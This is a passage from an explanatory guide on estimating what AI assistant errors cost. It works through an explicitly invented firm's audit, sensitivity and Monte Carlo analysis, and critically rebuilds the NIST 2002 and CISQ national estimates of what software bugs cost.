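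The error cost Google the work of replacing the demonstration, the wasted part of the advertising budget and any lasting loss of customers. Nobody outside Google knows these amounts. The fall in Alphabet's market value was at most investors' one-day guess at what the lasting loss of customers would cost shareholders. A fall in share price already reflects the refunds, fines and lost sales that investors expect, so adding those items to the fall in market value counts them twice.

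## A complete estimate for one firm

The firm in this section and all its inputs are invented, so the totals are not evidence about real AI assistants. The firm has 1,000 employees who each use an assistant for 20 tasks a week, 46 weeks a year, which makes 920,000 tasks a year. Management wants to know whether to keep the assistant, so the estimate compares using it with doing the same work without AI. It covers only tasks that staff would have done anyway and only losses that the firm itself would bear.

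| Invented input | With AI | Without AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking and rework per task | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | Recordings from a randomized trial |
| Tasks with an escaped error | 24 of 400 (6%) | 16 of 400 (4%) | Blind audits of the same trial |
| Total time saved per task | 6 minutes | | The same trial, timed from request to hand-over |
| Unit cost of an escaped error | $140 | $140 | Repair list and refunds, averaged over all escaped errors, including those that cost nothing |

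An hour of staff time costs the firm $60 in pay and benefits, so a minute costs $1.

### Gross cost, excess cost and net gain

Four minutes of checking and rework on each of 920,000 tasks cost $3.68 million. At an error rate of 6%, 55,200 tasks go out with an error, and at $140 each they cost $7.73 million. The gross error cost is therefore $11.4 million. The same steps for work without AI give $1.84 million for checking and rework, plus $5.15 million for 36,800 escaped errors:

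| Millions of dollars a year | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking and rework | 3.68 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| Downstream losses | 7.73 | 5.15 | 2.58 |
| Total | 11.41 | 6.99 | 4.42 |

The excess error cost is $4.4 million. The other 61% of the gross figure would still be there if the firm cancelled the assistant.

The assistant also saves 920,000 × 6 minutes, or 92,000 hours, worth $5.52 million. The 18,400 extra escaped errors cost $2.58 million, which leaves a net gain of $2.9 million a year before subscription fees. At $30 a month per user, fees would reduce this by $360,000.

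Only part of the $4.4 million excess error cost should be subtracted from the value of the time saved. The trial timed each task until hand-over, so the 6 minutes saved already account for the time the worker spent checking and repairing the draft. The $4.4 million includes $1.84 million for the extra checking and rework, so subtracting all of it would count those minutes twice and understate the net gain at $1.1 million.

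The calculation also works with the full excess cost, as long as the time saved excludes checking and rework. The assistant saves 8 minutes a task on other work and adds 2 minutes of checking and rework. The 8 minutes are worth $7.36 million, and subtracting the excess cost of $4.42 million again leaves $2.94 million. An analyst who receives a figure for time saved should therefore ask whether it includes checking and rework.

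Lijo's withdrawn measure counted repairs twice in the same way. In his simulations, its estimate of the share of time saved was too low by exactly the error rate of the drafts, so an assistant that got 30% of its drafts wrong scored 30 percentage points too low.

### What 400 audits can settle

The excess error rate is 2 percentage points, but it comes from only 40 errors in 800 tasks. For two independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

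*√(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 400 + 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 400) = 1.54 percentage points*

The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, or −1.02 to +5.02 points. The extra escaped errors therefore cost between −$1.3 million (if the assistant prevents errors) and $6.5 million. The net result ranges from a gain of $6.8 million to a loss of $0.9 million, so the assistant could be making or losing the firm money. The interval would be a little wider if several of the audited tasks came from the same worker.

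The firm would need about 1,860 audits in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points. But to decide whether to keep the assistant, it only needs to know whether the gap is below 4.3 points. At $140 an error, the 6 minutes saved on each task cover the cost of up to 4.3 extra errors per hundred tasks. If the true gap is 2 points, about 1,400 audits in each arm would usually be enough to show that it is below 4.3.

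The break-even error cost is $6 ÷ 0.02, or $300, more than twice the firm's estimate of $140. At the upper end of the interval, the break-even cost falls to $120, which is below the firm's estimate.

### Changing one input at a time

The break-even error cost is a switching value for the cost of an error. A switching value is the value an input would need to reach for a project to stop being worthwhile. In *The Green Book* (2026), its manual for appraising public spending, the UK finance ministry, HM Treasury, asks analysts to give switching values and to show how the result moves when a key assumption changes. In HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), an imaginary project has an initial investment of £2 million and a switching value of £2.58 million, so costs could overrun by 29% before the project stopped being worthwhile.

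The imaginary firm can do the same for each of its inputs:

| Input | Range | Net gain across the range | Switching value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess error rate | −1.02 to 5.02 points | $6.8 million to −$0.9 million | 4.3 points |
| Time saved per task | 3 to 9 minutes | $0.2 million to $5.7 million | 2.8 minutes |
| Unit cost of an error | $40 to $280 | $4.8 million to $0.4 million | $300 |
| Cost of an hour | $45 to $75 | $1.6 million to $4.3 million | $28 |
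| Tasks a year | 850,000 to 1,000,000 | $2.7 million to $3.2 million | None |

The ranges for errors and time are 95% intervals from the trial. Department heads supplied the lowest and highest unit costs, the wage range came from payroll, and the number of tasks came from past usage logs. The excess error rate matters most and is the only input that can turn the gain into a loss by itself. The number of tasks changes the size of the total but cannot change its sign, so an exact count is of little use for this decision.

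The first set of inputs assumes that an error costs $140 whether or not the worker used AI, and the table leaves this assumption out. There is reason to doubt it, because people who used GPT-4 in the consultants' trial wrote more persuasive wrong answers. If the average escaped error costs $160 with AI and still $140 without it, the firm loses another $1.1 million, since the extra $20 applies to all 55,200 errors made with AI, not just the 18,400 extra ones. If the average cost with AI is $193, the net gain disappears. This is another reason for graders to record severity in both arms.

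The estimate of time saved may also be too high if it comes from a vendor's forecast or a pilot with keen volunteers. HM Treasury requires an explicit correction for optimism, based where possible on how far off the organization's past forecasts were. Suppose the firm's earlier software purchases delivered two-thirds of the savings that their sponsors expected. Applying the same ratio would cut the time saved from 6 minutes to 4 and the net gain to $1.1 million. An estimate from a properly randomized trial of ordinary staff needs a much smaller correction, or none.

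### A rare loss of $10 million

The estimate so far leaves out rare, large losses. Suppose the firm also has a 2% chance each year of losing $10 million because of an error by the assistant, such as a wrong clause copied into hundreds of contracts. The expected loss is 2% of $10 million, or $200,000 a year, which lowers the net gain from $2.94 million to $2.74 million.

In 98 years out of 100 the loss is zero, and in the other two the firm ends the year about $7 million worse off than without the assistant, so no year will look like that average. The chance of at least one such loss over ten years is 18%. A 95% interval for this loss alone in a single year would run from zero to zero, because the loss happens less than 2.5% of the time. HM Treasury warns that confidence intervals and 90th percentiles often fail to capture such risks, so the report should describe the rare loss on its own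 line.

Most of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from the 2% yearly chance of a disaster. That chance would have to reach 29% before the expected loss cancelled the net gain. But if the firm has used assistants for three years without a disaster, its own record can't rule out 29%, because it is consistent with any yearly chance up to 63%. The firm has to rely on incomplete records of other firms' incidents, or on its own analysis of how such an error could happen and who would stop it.

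If people working without AI would have made an error this expensive in one year out of 200, the assistant adds only 1.5 percentage points to the annual risk, and the expected excess loss is $150,000. If the $140 unit cost already includes a share of a past disaster, the firm has to subtract that share before adding the rare loss.

Whether a firm should base its decision on an average depends on its size. A company with $2 billion in revenue can treat the risk as a $200,000 annual cost. But if a $10 million loss would bankrupt a smaller company, that company should be willing to pay well over $200,000 a year to avoid the risk, by restricting what the assistant may do or by buying insurance.

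### Varying everything at once

Changing one input at a time misses the effect of changing several together. The firm still gains if the excess error rate is 3.5 points and the cost per error stays at $140, or if the cost per error is $250 and the excess rate stays at 2 points. If both are higher, it loses $2.5 million. *Conduct Risk And Uncertainty Analysis*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, explains that many inputs can change together in reality, so an estimate needs an analysis of their combined effect.

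The usual method is a Monte Carlo simulation, which a spreadsheet can handle:

1. Write the net gain as a formula: *tasks × (minutes saved × cost of a minute − excess error rate × unit cost)*.
2. Give each uncertain input a probability distribution instead of a single value.
3. Draw one random value for every input and calculate the net gain.
4. Repeat 10,000 times, sort the results, and read off the average, the percentiles and the share of results below zero.

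The firm can draw the excess error rate from a normal distribution with an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.0154, which in Excel is *NORM.INV(RAND(), 0.02, 0.0154)*. The time saved can also be normal, with 95% of draws between 3 and 9 minutes. The unit cost should not be normal, because a few expensive errors stretch its range upward. The firm can use a triangular distribution instead, which requires only a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum, here $40, $100 and $280. Its average is the sum of these values divided by three, or $140.

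The most likely unit cost is $40 below the average, so using it would overstate the net gain by $0.7 million, at $3.7 million. GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods* gives a larger example, a drone program in which analysts estimated seven components. The most likely costs add up to $2.47 billion for 32 aircraft. In the simulation, the program had about a 15% chance of costing that much or less, and the median was $2.61 billion. HM Treasury defines a central estimate as the most likely value but also allows the expected value, which is the better choice when the range is lopsided.

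The firm can add the rare loss as a yes-or-no event, by subtracting $10 million in a random 2% of the draws. GAO's method for specific risks works the same way, as GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis with Risk Drivers* describes: in a draw where the event does not happen, the cost stays as it was. With the cost of an hour and the number of tasks held fixed, the simulation gives approximately these results:

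| | Ordinary errors only | With the rare loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average net gain | $2.9 million | $2.7 million |
| Middle result | $3.1 million | $3.1 million |
| Range of the middle 90% of results | −$1.8 million to $7.0 million | −$2.6 million to $7.0 million |
| Result in the worst 1% of draws, at best | −$4.5 million | −$7.2 million |
| Share of draws with a net loss | 13% | 15% |

The rare loss barely changes the average and doesn't visibly change the median, but it makes the worst outcomes much worse. The chance of an ordinary net loss is nearly twice the 7% that the error rate alone would produce.

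These percentages depend on the input ranges. GAO notes that experts' ranges have tended to cover only 60% to 85% of possible outcomes, so the department heads' range of $40 to $280 is probably too narrow. Analysts sometimes widen such ranges to compensate. GAO also warns against setting ranges with arbitrary percentages, such as plus or minus 20% for everything.

An estimate also needs ranges for the inputs that are hard to measure. GAO criticized a cost estimate for new US icebreakers because the Navy had modelled variation in design and construction but not in later phases, which made up about 75% of the lifetime cost. This firm would make the same mistake if it varied its minutes in the simulation but fixed the unit cost at $140, because downstream losses are about two-thirds of its gross error cost.

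The simulation above draws each input independently, but some of the inputs are related. Workers who check less save more time but let more errors through, so the time saved and the excess error rate tend to rise together, and their effects on the net gain partly offset each other. If the uncertainties in the two had a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the net gain would fall from $2.7 million to about $2.1 million. Both estimates come from the same trial, so the firm can preserve the link by randomly sampling workers from the trial with replacement and recalculating both averages from each sample. The unit cost includes staff time, so a draw with a high wage should raise the unit cost too.

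### Which input to measure next

The input with the largest effect on the result is often a good candidate for more measurement, but more information is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) explain in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* how health researchers estimate this value using the expected value of partial perfect information, which is the average benefit of learning one input exactly before deciding.

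For the excess error rate, the calculation goes as follows. On current evidence the firm would keep the assistant. Exact knowledge of the error rate would change that only if the rate were above 4.3 points, which has about a 7% chance. In those cases, dropping the assistant would avoid an average loss of about $875,000 a year, and 7% of that is about $60,000. (This treats the audit result as a probability distribution for the true rate, which is reasonable if the firm had no earlier evidence.) Leaving out the rare loss, the values are roughly:

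| What the firm learns exactly | Value per year of use |
|---|---|
| Unit cost of an error | $0 |
| Time saved | $9,000 |
| Excess error rate | $60,000 |
| Excess error rate and unit cost | $175,000 |
| All three | $240,000 |

Learning the unit cost alone is worth nothing because even its highest value, $280, is below the $300 break-even. Learning it together with the error rate is worth nearly three times as much as learning the error rate alone, because the unit cost determines how high an error rate the firm can accept. Ranking the inputs by the value of learning each one alone would have put the unit cost last.

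A real study gives imperfect information, so it is worth less than these amounts. Raising the audits from 400 to 1,860 in each arm, enough to detect the gap, would be worth about $34,000 per year of use. If each audit takes half an hour, the 2,920 extra audits cost $87,600, so they would pay for themselves only if the firm could use the answer for about three years. Few model versions last that long, so the extra audits would usually cost more than they are worth.

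The firm should estimate the average cost of an escaped error before it pays for more audits. Its graders have already found 40 escaped errors, and tracing the consequences might take two hours per error, or $4,800 in total. If the average cost is near $80, the assistant is worth keeping at any excess rate below 7.5 points, and further audits are pointless. If it is near $250, the limit is 2.4 points, very close to the current estimate, and further audits would be much more valuable. Forty errors will not give a precise average when a few are expensive, but they may be enough to distinguish $80 from $250.

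### A one-page format

HM Treasury recommends a summary table with the same headings for every option, so that readers do not reduce an appraisal to a single ratio. Its template asks for the key uncertainties beside each expected value, and includes a column for effects that analysts cannot price. A firm's report on AI errors can follow the same principle. Filled in for the imaginary firm, it looks like this:

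| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to keep the assistant for another year |
| Scope | 920,000 tasks a year by 1,000 users; name and version of the model; months covered |
| Compared with | The same tasks done without AI |
| Whose losses | The firm's only, including refunds; clients' uncompensated losses left out |
| What counts as an error | Anything the task's owner would send back |
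| Measured inputs | 6 minutes saved per task (3 to 9); excess error rate 2 points (−1 to +5), from 400 blind audits per arm |
| Estimated inputs | Unit cost $140 ($40 to $280), from repair records and department heads |
| Gross error cost | $11 million |
| Excess error cost | $4.4 million, of which $1.8 million is checking and rework |
| Net gain before fees | $2.9 million; 90% of simulated results between −$1.8 million and $7.0 million; 13% chance of a loss |
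| Rare losses | Assumed 2% yearly chance of a $10 million loss; lowers the average gain to $2.7 million |
| What would reverse the decision | Unit cost above $300, excess error rate above 4.3 points, or less than 2.8 minutes saved |
| Not priced | Staff learning less, clients' trust |
| Next measurement | Trace the 40 errors that the audits found, for about $4,800 |
| Author and date | Who made the estimate, what they sell, and when to repeat it |

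The firm should report dollar totals to no more than two significant figures, because the audits aren't precise enough to support a third. It should not write the net gain as "$2.9 million ± $4.4 million", because the possible outcomes extend further below the average than above it. It should attach the spreadsheet to the page, with hours and wages in separate cells, so that a reader who thinks an error costs $400 can enter that and see the gain become a loss of $1.8 million.

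## How national figures for the cost of software bugs were built

To estimate a national cost, an analyst scales up costs measured at a few firms to millions of workers, which also scales up any error in the original measurements. Researchers have done this for software bugs in the United States, and two of their totals are documented well enough to examine in detail. A 2002 study for NIST, the US standards agency, estimated the cost at $59.5 billion a year, about 0.6% of gross domestic product (GDP) at the time. In 2022, the Consortium for Information & Software Quality (CISQ), an industry group that develops standards for measuring software, estimated it at $2.41 trillion, about 10% of GDP.

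### Rebuilding the $59.5 billion

NIST commissioned the study from the Research Triangle Institute (RTI), a contract research organization. For NIST's *The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing* (2002), RTI's researchers studied car and aircraft manufacturers, which use design software, and banks and credit unions, which use software and network equipment for electronic payments. In both industries they questioned the companies that develop the software as well as those that use it. They worked out a cost per person and multiplied it by national employment:

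| Group | People | Cost per person | Total ($ billions) | Achievable saving ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software testers | 302,450 | $69,945 | 21.16 | 10.57 |
| Manufacturing and construction workers | 25.0 million | $459 | 11.46 | 3.38 |
| Service workers | 74.1 million | $362 | 26.86 | 8.30 |
| All | | | 59.48 | 22.25 |

The researchers estimated the number of testers by assuming, after talking to companies, that testing and debugging take up 10% of the time of 585,000 programmers and 35% of the time of 697,000 software engineers. The cost per tester is a weighted average of $52,869 for companies that make design software and $75,607 for companies that make payment software for banks. The payment software figure gets about three-quarters of the weight because service industries employ about three times as many people as manufacturing.

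The researchers calculated users' costs per worker by dividing an industry's estimated losses by its number of employees. They estimated that bugs cost car and aircraft makers $1,467 million a year, or $459 for each of their 3.2 million employees, and cost banks and credit unions $1,006 million, or $362 for each of their 2.8 million employees. They then applied the $459 to everyone in manufacturing and construction and the $362 to everyone in services, including shop assistants and estate agents.

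### What the $59.5 billion measures

NIST's summary of the study describes the $59.5 billion as what the economy would gain if developers could find and remove every bug instantly, and calls this unattainable. The calculation behind the table is slightly different and does not treat developers and users the same way.

For developers, the researchers assumed that programmers would make as many mistakes as before, and estimated how much time companies would save by finding each mistake in the stage of work where it was made. The saving came to 45% of national spending on testing, or about $21 billion of the roughly $47 billion implied by the study's figures. The total leaves out the other $26 billion, although that money also pays for finding and fixing bugs.

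The $38.3 billion for users covers the cost of dealing with bugs and of avoiding them, for instance by running backup systems or investigating products before buying. The total therefore adds an avoidable cost for developers to something close to a gross cost for users.

The estimate of $22.2 billion in achievable savings assumes better but still imperfect testing. Developers described how much earlier they would find bugs with better tools, and the researchers calculated how much users would save if there were half as many bugs. That would remove only 30% of users' costs, because a company that keeps a backup system in case its software fails will still want one if the software fails half as often.

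### Four interviews and 277 questionnaires

For the design-software half of the developer estimate, the researchers interviewed ten developers, but only four, from three companies, completed most of the questionnaire. Some developers treated their testing data as confidential, but the most common reason for not answering was that the company didn't track the numbers. When the researchers asked developers without data to estimate where their bugs arose and where they found them, nearly all declined.

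The answers look like judgments too. Developers put the time to fix a mistake in the requirements at 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 hours, depending on which of five successive stages it turned up in. Measured times would hardly be so regular. (They also rise only fivefold, far short of the hundredfold in the IBM ratios.)

Among users, the researchers contacted 976 car and aircraft companies, and 179 of them (18%) completed the survey. In banking, 98 companies did, about 7%. Firms with expensive bug problems may have been more likely to answer, or less likely because they were too busy, and the results don't show which. The sampling was otherwise sensible. The researchers approached all the major car and aircraft makers and as many other large companies as they could, then added a random sample of smaller ones, so the estimate did not depend on whether a random draw included the largest companies.

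Laurent Bossavit, who traced the IBM ratios to a set of course notes, also tried to rebuild the NIST total from the survey answers. He gave up after a few steps because the numbers did not add up. By his count, the developers' share of the cost was based on answers from fewer than 15 developers. He also objected that the answers were opinions about the previous year's costs. One questionnaire allowed 25 minutes for about 40 questions, including any search through company records, or less than 40 seconds per question.

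Bossavit's strangest finding was that the survey table for car and aircraft makers seemed to imply an average cost of $4 million per minor bug. If that were right, the industry's total of $1,467 million would cover fewer than 370 minor bugs a year among 3.2 million employees. Minor bugs also appeared to cost more than major ones in large companies. He hoped he had misread the table, and he may have. If he read it correctly, some of the inputs to the national total are absurd.

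The developers' answers give a very different cost per bug. The study puts the average time to investigate and fix a bug at 3.9 hours and a tester's time at $67.60 an hour, so a bug costs the developer about $264. That figure covers only repair, while the national total also includes users' losses, so dividing the total by a number of bugs gives neither the repair cost nor the users' loss per bug.

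The later steps of the calculation are easier to check, and they contain at least one error. The study's tables list how often developers find each kind of bug at each stage and how long it takes to fix there. Multiplying them out gives an average of 3.75 hours per bug, falling to 2.06 if developers found every bug immediately, a saving of 45%. The study reports 3.9 and 2.4 hours, a saving of 38%. It uses an average of 13.1 hours for bugs found after release, although its own inputs imply 10.5, and it calculates the ideal case with averages that still include bugs found late. If the error affects only the design-software companies, correcting it adds a small amount, about $0.7 billion, to the national total.

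### From 5% of the economy to all of it

The two industries make up about 5% of the US economy. Their own costs came to $5.85 billion, so nine-tenths of the $59.5 billion is extrapolation.

NIST's researchers warned that costs per worker probably vary by industry and that readers should treat the national totals as approximations, meant mainly to show the order of magnitude. They would have preferred to scale up by the number of people who operate and maintain software, but they found those people too hard to count and used total employment instead. This choice matters most in services. If bugs cost half as much per worker in other services as in banking, which is plausible because so many service workers are in shops, the national total falls by $13 billion.

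The researchers were more confident about developers because they expected the cost per tester to be similar whatever industry the software was for. In their own results, however, the cost per tester was 43% higher for payment software than for design software, while the cost per worker among users differed by only 27%.

The study also lists costs it left out, all of which would raise the total. Including the 19.9 million government employees at $362 each would add $7.2 billion. The study excludes households and failures of software whose failure can kill people, such as the code that controls airbags or antilock brakes. The banking estimate omits customers' delays when a system goes down and the cost of errors in their transactions. The total could therefore be too low as well as too high, and the study gives no interval to show by how much.

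### The parts of $2.08 trillion

Herb Krasner, a retired professor of software engineering at the University of Texas at Austin, produced CISQ's national estimates without running a survey. His slides, *The $$ of Poor SW Quality* (CISQ, 2021), describe the method as extrapolation from 88 existing online sources combined with expert knowledge, and the result as a "1st order approximation".

In a press release, CISQ (2021) put the total for 2020 at $2.08 trillion and listed three parts: $1.56 trillion for software failures, $520 billion for old systems and $260 billion for unsuccessful projects. These parts add up to $2.34 trillion. The total is lower because Krasner (2021), in the full report, *The Cost of Poor Software Quality in the US*, counted only half of the $520 billion, thinking that the costs of old systems and of failures might overlap. He gave no evidence for choosing half. In the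 same report's appendix on the 2018 estimate, he judged the overlap small enough to ignore.

*Software failures.* This part makes up three-quarters of the total, and it comes from a list of news stories. Tricentis, a company that sells software testing tools, collected 606 failures at 314 companies that had been in the news in 2017 and put the losses at $1.7 trillion. Krasner assigned 75% of this to the United States, because it produces about that share of the output of the English-speaking countries. That gave $1.275 trillion, which he used for 2018. The figure for 2020 is 22.5% higher, the growth that he expected if failures increased by 7% a year along with the amount of software:

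*$1.7 trillion × 0.75 × 1.07³ = $1.56 trillion*

It is unclear what the $1.7 trillion consists of. Tricentis' *5th annual report demonstrates social media's impact* (2018), a press release, calls it lost revenue. Matteson (2018), in *Software failure caused $1.7 trillion in financial losses in 2017*, calls it financial losses, and Krasner calls it a loss of assets. These are different things. Some lost revenue goes to a competitor or arrives later, and if the assets are shares, their price may recover, as Alphabet's did.

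The average of $2.8 billion per failure is also hard to reconcile with the cases Krasner describes. His table of prominent failures from 2018 to 2020 includes only one that cost more than $1 billion, Boeing's 737 Max airliner, at $18.7 billion, and he says it was not exactly a classic software failure. Reaching $1.56 trillion would take about 83 losses of that size every year.

*Unsuccessful projects.* Krasner started from $1.6 trillion of US spending on information technology (IT) and assumed that a quarter of it, $400 billion, went to development projects. The Standish Group, a research firm, classifies 19% of projects as cancelled and 47% as "challenged", meaning late, over budget or of low quality. Krasner counted 65% of the $400 billion as lost, so the full cost of a useful system delivered a month late counts as a loss. Counting only cancelled projects would give $76 billion.

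The 46% rise in the estimated cost of bad projects since 2018, from $177.5 billion, comes from a change of method. The share of projects that were bad fell from 71% to 65%. Krasner multiplied this share by a quarter of IT workers' pay in the 2018 calculation, but by a quarter of all IT spending, which includes devices and telecommunications, in the 2020 calculation.

Krasner assigned the other three-quarters of IT spending, $1.2 trillion, to running and maintaining existing systems. He then took the midpoint between a lower bound of $240 billion, for correcting faults alone, and an upper bound of $800 billion, for everything he classed as waste. That waste includes the time programmers spend reading code to understand it, some of which would be necessary even if the code were better.

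Krasner gives at least one alternative for each part. For failures, he also multiplied the worldwide news total by a more cautious US share of about one-third and got $686 billion, less than half the number he used.

| Part of the 2020 total ($ billions) | Krasner's choice | Lower alternative | Higher alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software failures | 1,560 | 686 | 1,560 |
| Unsuccessful projects | 260 | 76 | 260 |
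| Old systems | 260 | 120 | 800 |
| Total | 2,080 | 882 | 2,620 |

For old systems, the lower alternative is half of the lower bound, and the higher alternative is the whole upper bound. The range from $0.9 trillion to $2.6 trillion shows only how much the total changes with different choices among numbers in the same report. It is not a confidence interval, since even the low end depends on the Tricentis list.

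CISQ has also published several totals for 2018. CISQ (2018) announced approximately $2.8 trillion. Krasner's later report says that the year's categories add up to $3.73 trillion, a sum that relied on a "knowingly incorrect" assumption that none of them overlapped, and revises the total to $2.1 trillion. The revision removed technical debt (the estimated future cost of cleaning up badly written code) and the separate entry for fixing bugs, but kept the whole cost of old systems. The 2020 total includes only half the cost of old systems, so the total seems to have stayed flat at $2.1 trillion from 2018 to 2020. Treating old systems the same way in both years gives a rise of 12% if their whole cost is counted, or 18% if half is.

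### How $2.08 trillion became $2.41 trillion

CISQ's *The Cost of Poor Software Quality in the US* (2022) explains its estimate on the last page of an appendix. Krasner assumed that the 2020 figures were close to right. He raised the figure for failures from $1.56 trillion to $1.8 trillion, adding 15% for inflation, and assumed no growth in the other parts. With old systems still counted at half their cost, the total is about $2.3 trillion. The appendix does not explain why the headline figure is $0.1 trillion higher.

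The update therefore contains no new measurement of failures. Three-quarters of the 2022 total still comes from the 2017 list of news stories, scaled by an assumed US share, an assumed growth rate and inflation.

Krasner suspected that $1.8 trillion was too low an estimate of the losses from software failures, based on the predicted cost of cybercrime. In Synopsys' *Software Quality Issues in the U.S. Cost an Estimated $2.41 Trillion* (2022), he cites a prediction that cybercrime would cost the world $7 trillion that year. The appendix takes the lower end of a range of $6 trillion to $7 trillion and multiplies it by 24%, the US share of world output, to get $1.44 trillion. That would be 80% of the $1.8 trillion, and he doubted that all other kinds of software failure made up only the remaining 20%.

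The argument depends on the accuracy of the worldwide prediction. Lukosiute and colleagues put the global damage from cybercrime at about $500 billion, and Krasner's figure for the US alone is nearly three times that. His 2020 report mentions that other studies had put the US cost at roughly $100 billion to $200 billion. A total for poor software also shouldn't include all cybercrime, because some thieves talk people into handing over passwords, which better code would not prevent.

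Synopsys, which sells tools that scan code for defects, and Undo, which sells debugging tools, sponsored the 2022 report. It recommends more use of tools for finding and fixing defects. Nothing in the report suggests that the sponsors changed any numbers, and Krasner is frank about how poor the data are, but a sponsor has little reason to ask for a lower estimate.

### Comparing the totals with GDP and wages

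The 2022 report gives US GDP as $23.35 trillion, so its estimate of $2.41 trillion is 10.3% of the economy. A national cost can be this large, but one would expect to see other evidence of it. In 2020, software failures alone would have cost $1.56 trillion, or 7.8% of GDP. Krasner's report for that year quotes an International Monetary Fund forecast that the economy would shrink by 4.3% in the pandemic, so failures would have cost nearly twice as much as that every year without economists noticing. One possible explanation is that much of the $1.56 trillion consists of postponed sales, falls in share prices and money that moved to competitors, rather than lost output. That would make the number less alarming, but also unsuitable for comparison with GDP.

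The $2.41 trillion is also 1.6 times CISQ's figure for the country's IT labor bill, $1.51 trillion. This ratio alone proves little, because a programmer earning $100,000 a year can make a mistake that costs an airline millions. A better test is to compare the labor bill with the parts of the $2.41 trillion that are mainly IT work, but that requires checking the labor bill itself.

The 2020 report puts the labor bill at $1.4 trillion. Krasner assumed eight million workers at an average of $150,000 each, which makes $1.2 trillion, and then averaged that with the $1.6 trillion of IT spending. Averaging the two makes no sense, because IT spending includes devices and phone lines, which are not pay. The official statistics in the same report list about 4.2 million computer and IT jobs with median pay of $88,240. Adding the IT managers, project managers and testers that he lists separately brings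 total pay to about $475 billion. That leaves out freelancers, some senior staff and the cost of benefits, but it is only a third of $1.4 trillion.

Krasner also estimated that Americans spent $607 billion on finding and fixing bugs in 2020. That is more than the $475 billion it would have cost if everyone in the official count had spent the whole year fixing bugs. He kept the $607 billion out of the total because he thought that the three main parts already contained it. But it started as half of an assumed labor bill, so it still shows how a generous assumption about wages carries through to everything calculated from it.

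The NIST total passes this kind of check easily. The study's $47 billion testing bill is about $37,000 for each of the country's 1.28 million programmers and software engineers, well below the annual cost of employing one. A total half or twice the size would also have passed, so the check doesn't show that the figure is accurate.

### What happened when people repeated the figures

NIST estimated the cost of inadequate software testing by comparing the present with perfect testing. People now usually quote its total as the cost of software bugs. That change of wording began in the study itself, where the researchers in one place describe their method as a way to approximate the "total economic costs of software bugs and errors". People who quote the number rarely mention the caveats about the 5% of the economy and about perfect testing being unattainable.

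Another common version puts the cost at between $22.2 billion and $59.5 billion. The lower figure is the estimated saving from better testing and the higher one is the estimated saving from perfect testing, so they are not the two ends of a range of uncertainty. Each has its own unknown margin of error, and the real saving from perfect testing could be $30 billion or $100 billion.

CISQ's figures changed more when others quoted them. Synopsys states on a web page about the 2022 report that the cost had risen to at least $2.41 trillion, "up from $1.31 trillion two years ago". The 2020 total was $2.08 trillion. The $1.31 trillion was the 2020 estimate of technical debt, which Krasner left out of the total because it is a future cost. The mistake makes a 16% rise look like 84%. Krasner assumed 15% inflation over those two years, so the cost had barely changed in real terms.

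In January 2023, Wright (2023) wrote in *The $2t cost of poor software quality*, on a New Zealand technology site, that the cost had nearly doubled in two years. She may have relied on Synopsys' comparison, since the totals in CISQ's reports do not support the claim. Her article and Synopsys' press release both count technical debt in the $2.41 trillion, but the CISQ report lists it separately, at $1.52 trillion, so it is unclear from these sources whether the total includes the debt.

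### What a national figure for AI errors would need

Any national total for AI errors, including the $67.4 billion that the next section examines, needs roughly this calculation behind it:

*National excess error cost = sum over industries of (users × assisted tasks per user × excess error cost per task)*

The cost per task has to come from trials and audits in several industries. NIST studied two, which is too few to show how much industries differ. If RTI had picked them at random and costs per worker were normally distributed across industries, the two values of $459 and $362 would give a 95% confidence interval for the average industry from below zero to about $1,000. Such an interval extends nine standard deviations either side of the average with two industries, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten, so going from two to five brings most of the improvement. The sample should also include small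 firms. In NIST's banking survey, bugs cost credit unions $318 per million dollars of deposits and loans, compared with $98 for banks.

The weights have to reflect how much people use AI. NIST's researchers used total employment because they couldn't count software users, but surveys now measure AI use directly. Gallup asks employees how often they use it at work. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they use it, which is less useful here because firms of all sizes count equally. If 20% of firms use AI and they employ 60% of the workforce, weighting by firms would give a total that is far too low. Neither survey counts tasks, so an analyst also needs logs or diaries from a sample of users.

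The imaginary firm of the previous section shows how much the weights matter. Its excess error cost was $4.4 million for 1,000 users, or about $4,400 each, at 20 assisted tasks a week. If all of a country's 100 million employees were like those users, the total would be $440 billion. But in Gallup's survey of February 2026, 13% of US employees used AI at work daily and another 37% used it less often. If the daily users resemble the firm's staff and the others do one assisted task a week, the total is $66 billion.

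The total also needs an interval, and scaling up the firm's estimate does not narrow it. That estimate relied on audits that found only 40 errors. Carrying that uncertainty through, with the checking time held fixed, gives a national range of about $8 billion to $120 billion. (The inputs are invented, so neither the range nor the $66 billion is an estimate for real AI assistants.) The true uncertainty would be wider, because data from one firm cannot show how much other firms differ from it. An analyst can include these differences by randomly resampling whole industries and firms, as well as tasks, and recalculating the total each time.

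Each loss should be counted once. An analyst who adds up surveys, repair lists and incident databases has to know how much they overlap, and halving one of them, as Krasner did, is a guess. Giving each hour one code and using a fixed threshold for incidents prevents double counting in a national total, as it does for a single firm. Refunds and compensation that firms pay one another are transfers, so they have to be excluded from a national total.

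Finally, all the inputs should describe the same period. CISQ could carry a 2017 list forward to 2022 and its estimate could still sound plausible, because few readers expected software failures to have changed much. AI models and the number of people using them change much faster. If an analyst multiplies the error rate of a model from early 2025 by the number of users in late 2026, the result doesn't describe the cost in either period.

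## Judging a published figure

Most people who need a figure for the cost of AI errors will search for one before they consider running an audit. They will soon find the claim that AI hallucinations, meaning statements that a language model invents, cost businesses $67.4 billion in 2024. It often appears with the claim that employees spend 4.3 hours a week checking AI output, at a cost of $14,200 each per year. Both sound like research results, and readers can look into whether they are by searching online.

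### Tracing a number to its source

Two researchers are unlikely to arrive separately at a figure as specific as 67.4 billion, so websites that repeat it probably copied it from one another. Searching for the exact figure in quotation marks, in each form that people use ("67.4 billion", "$67.4B"), finds these websites, while searching for the topic mostly finds the most popular of them.

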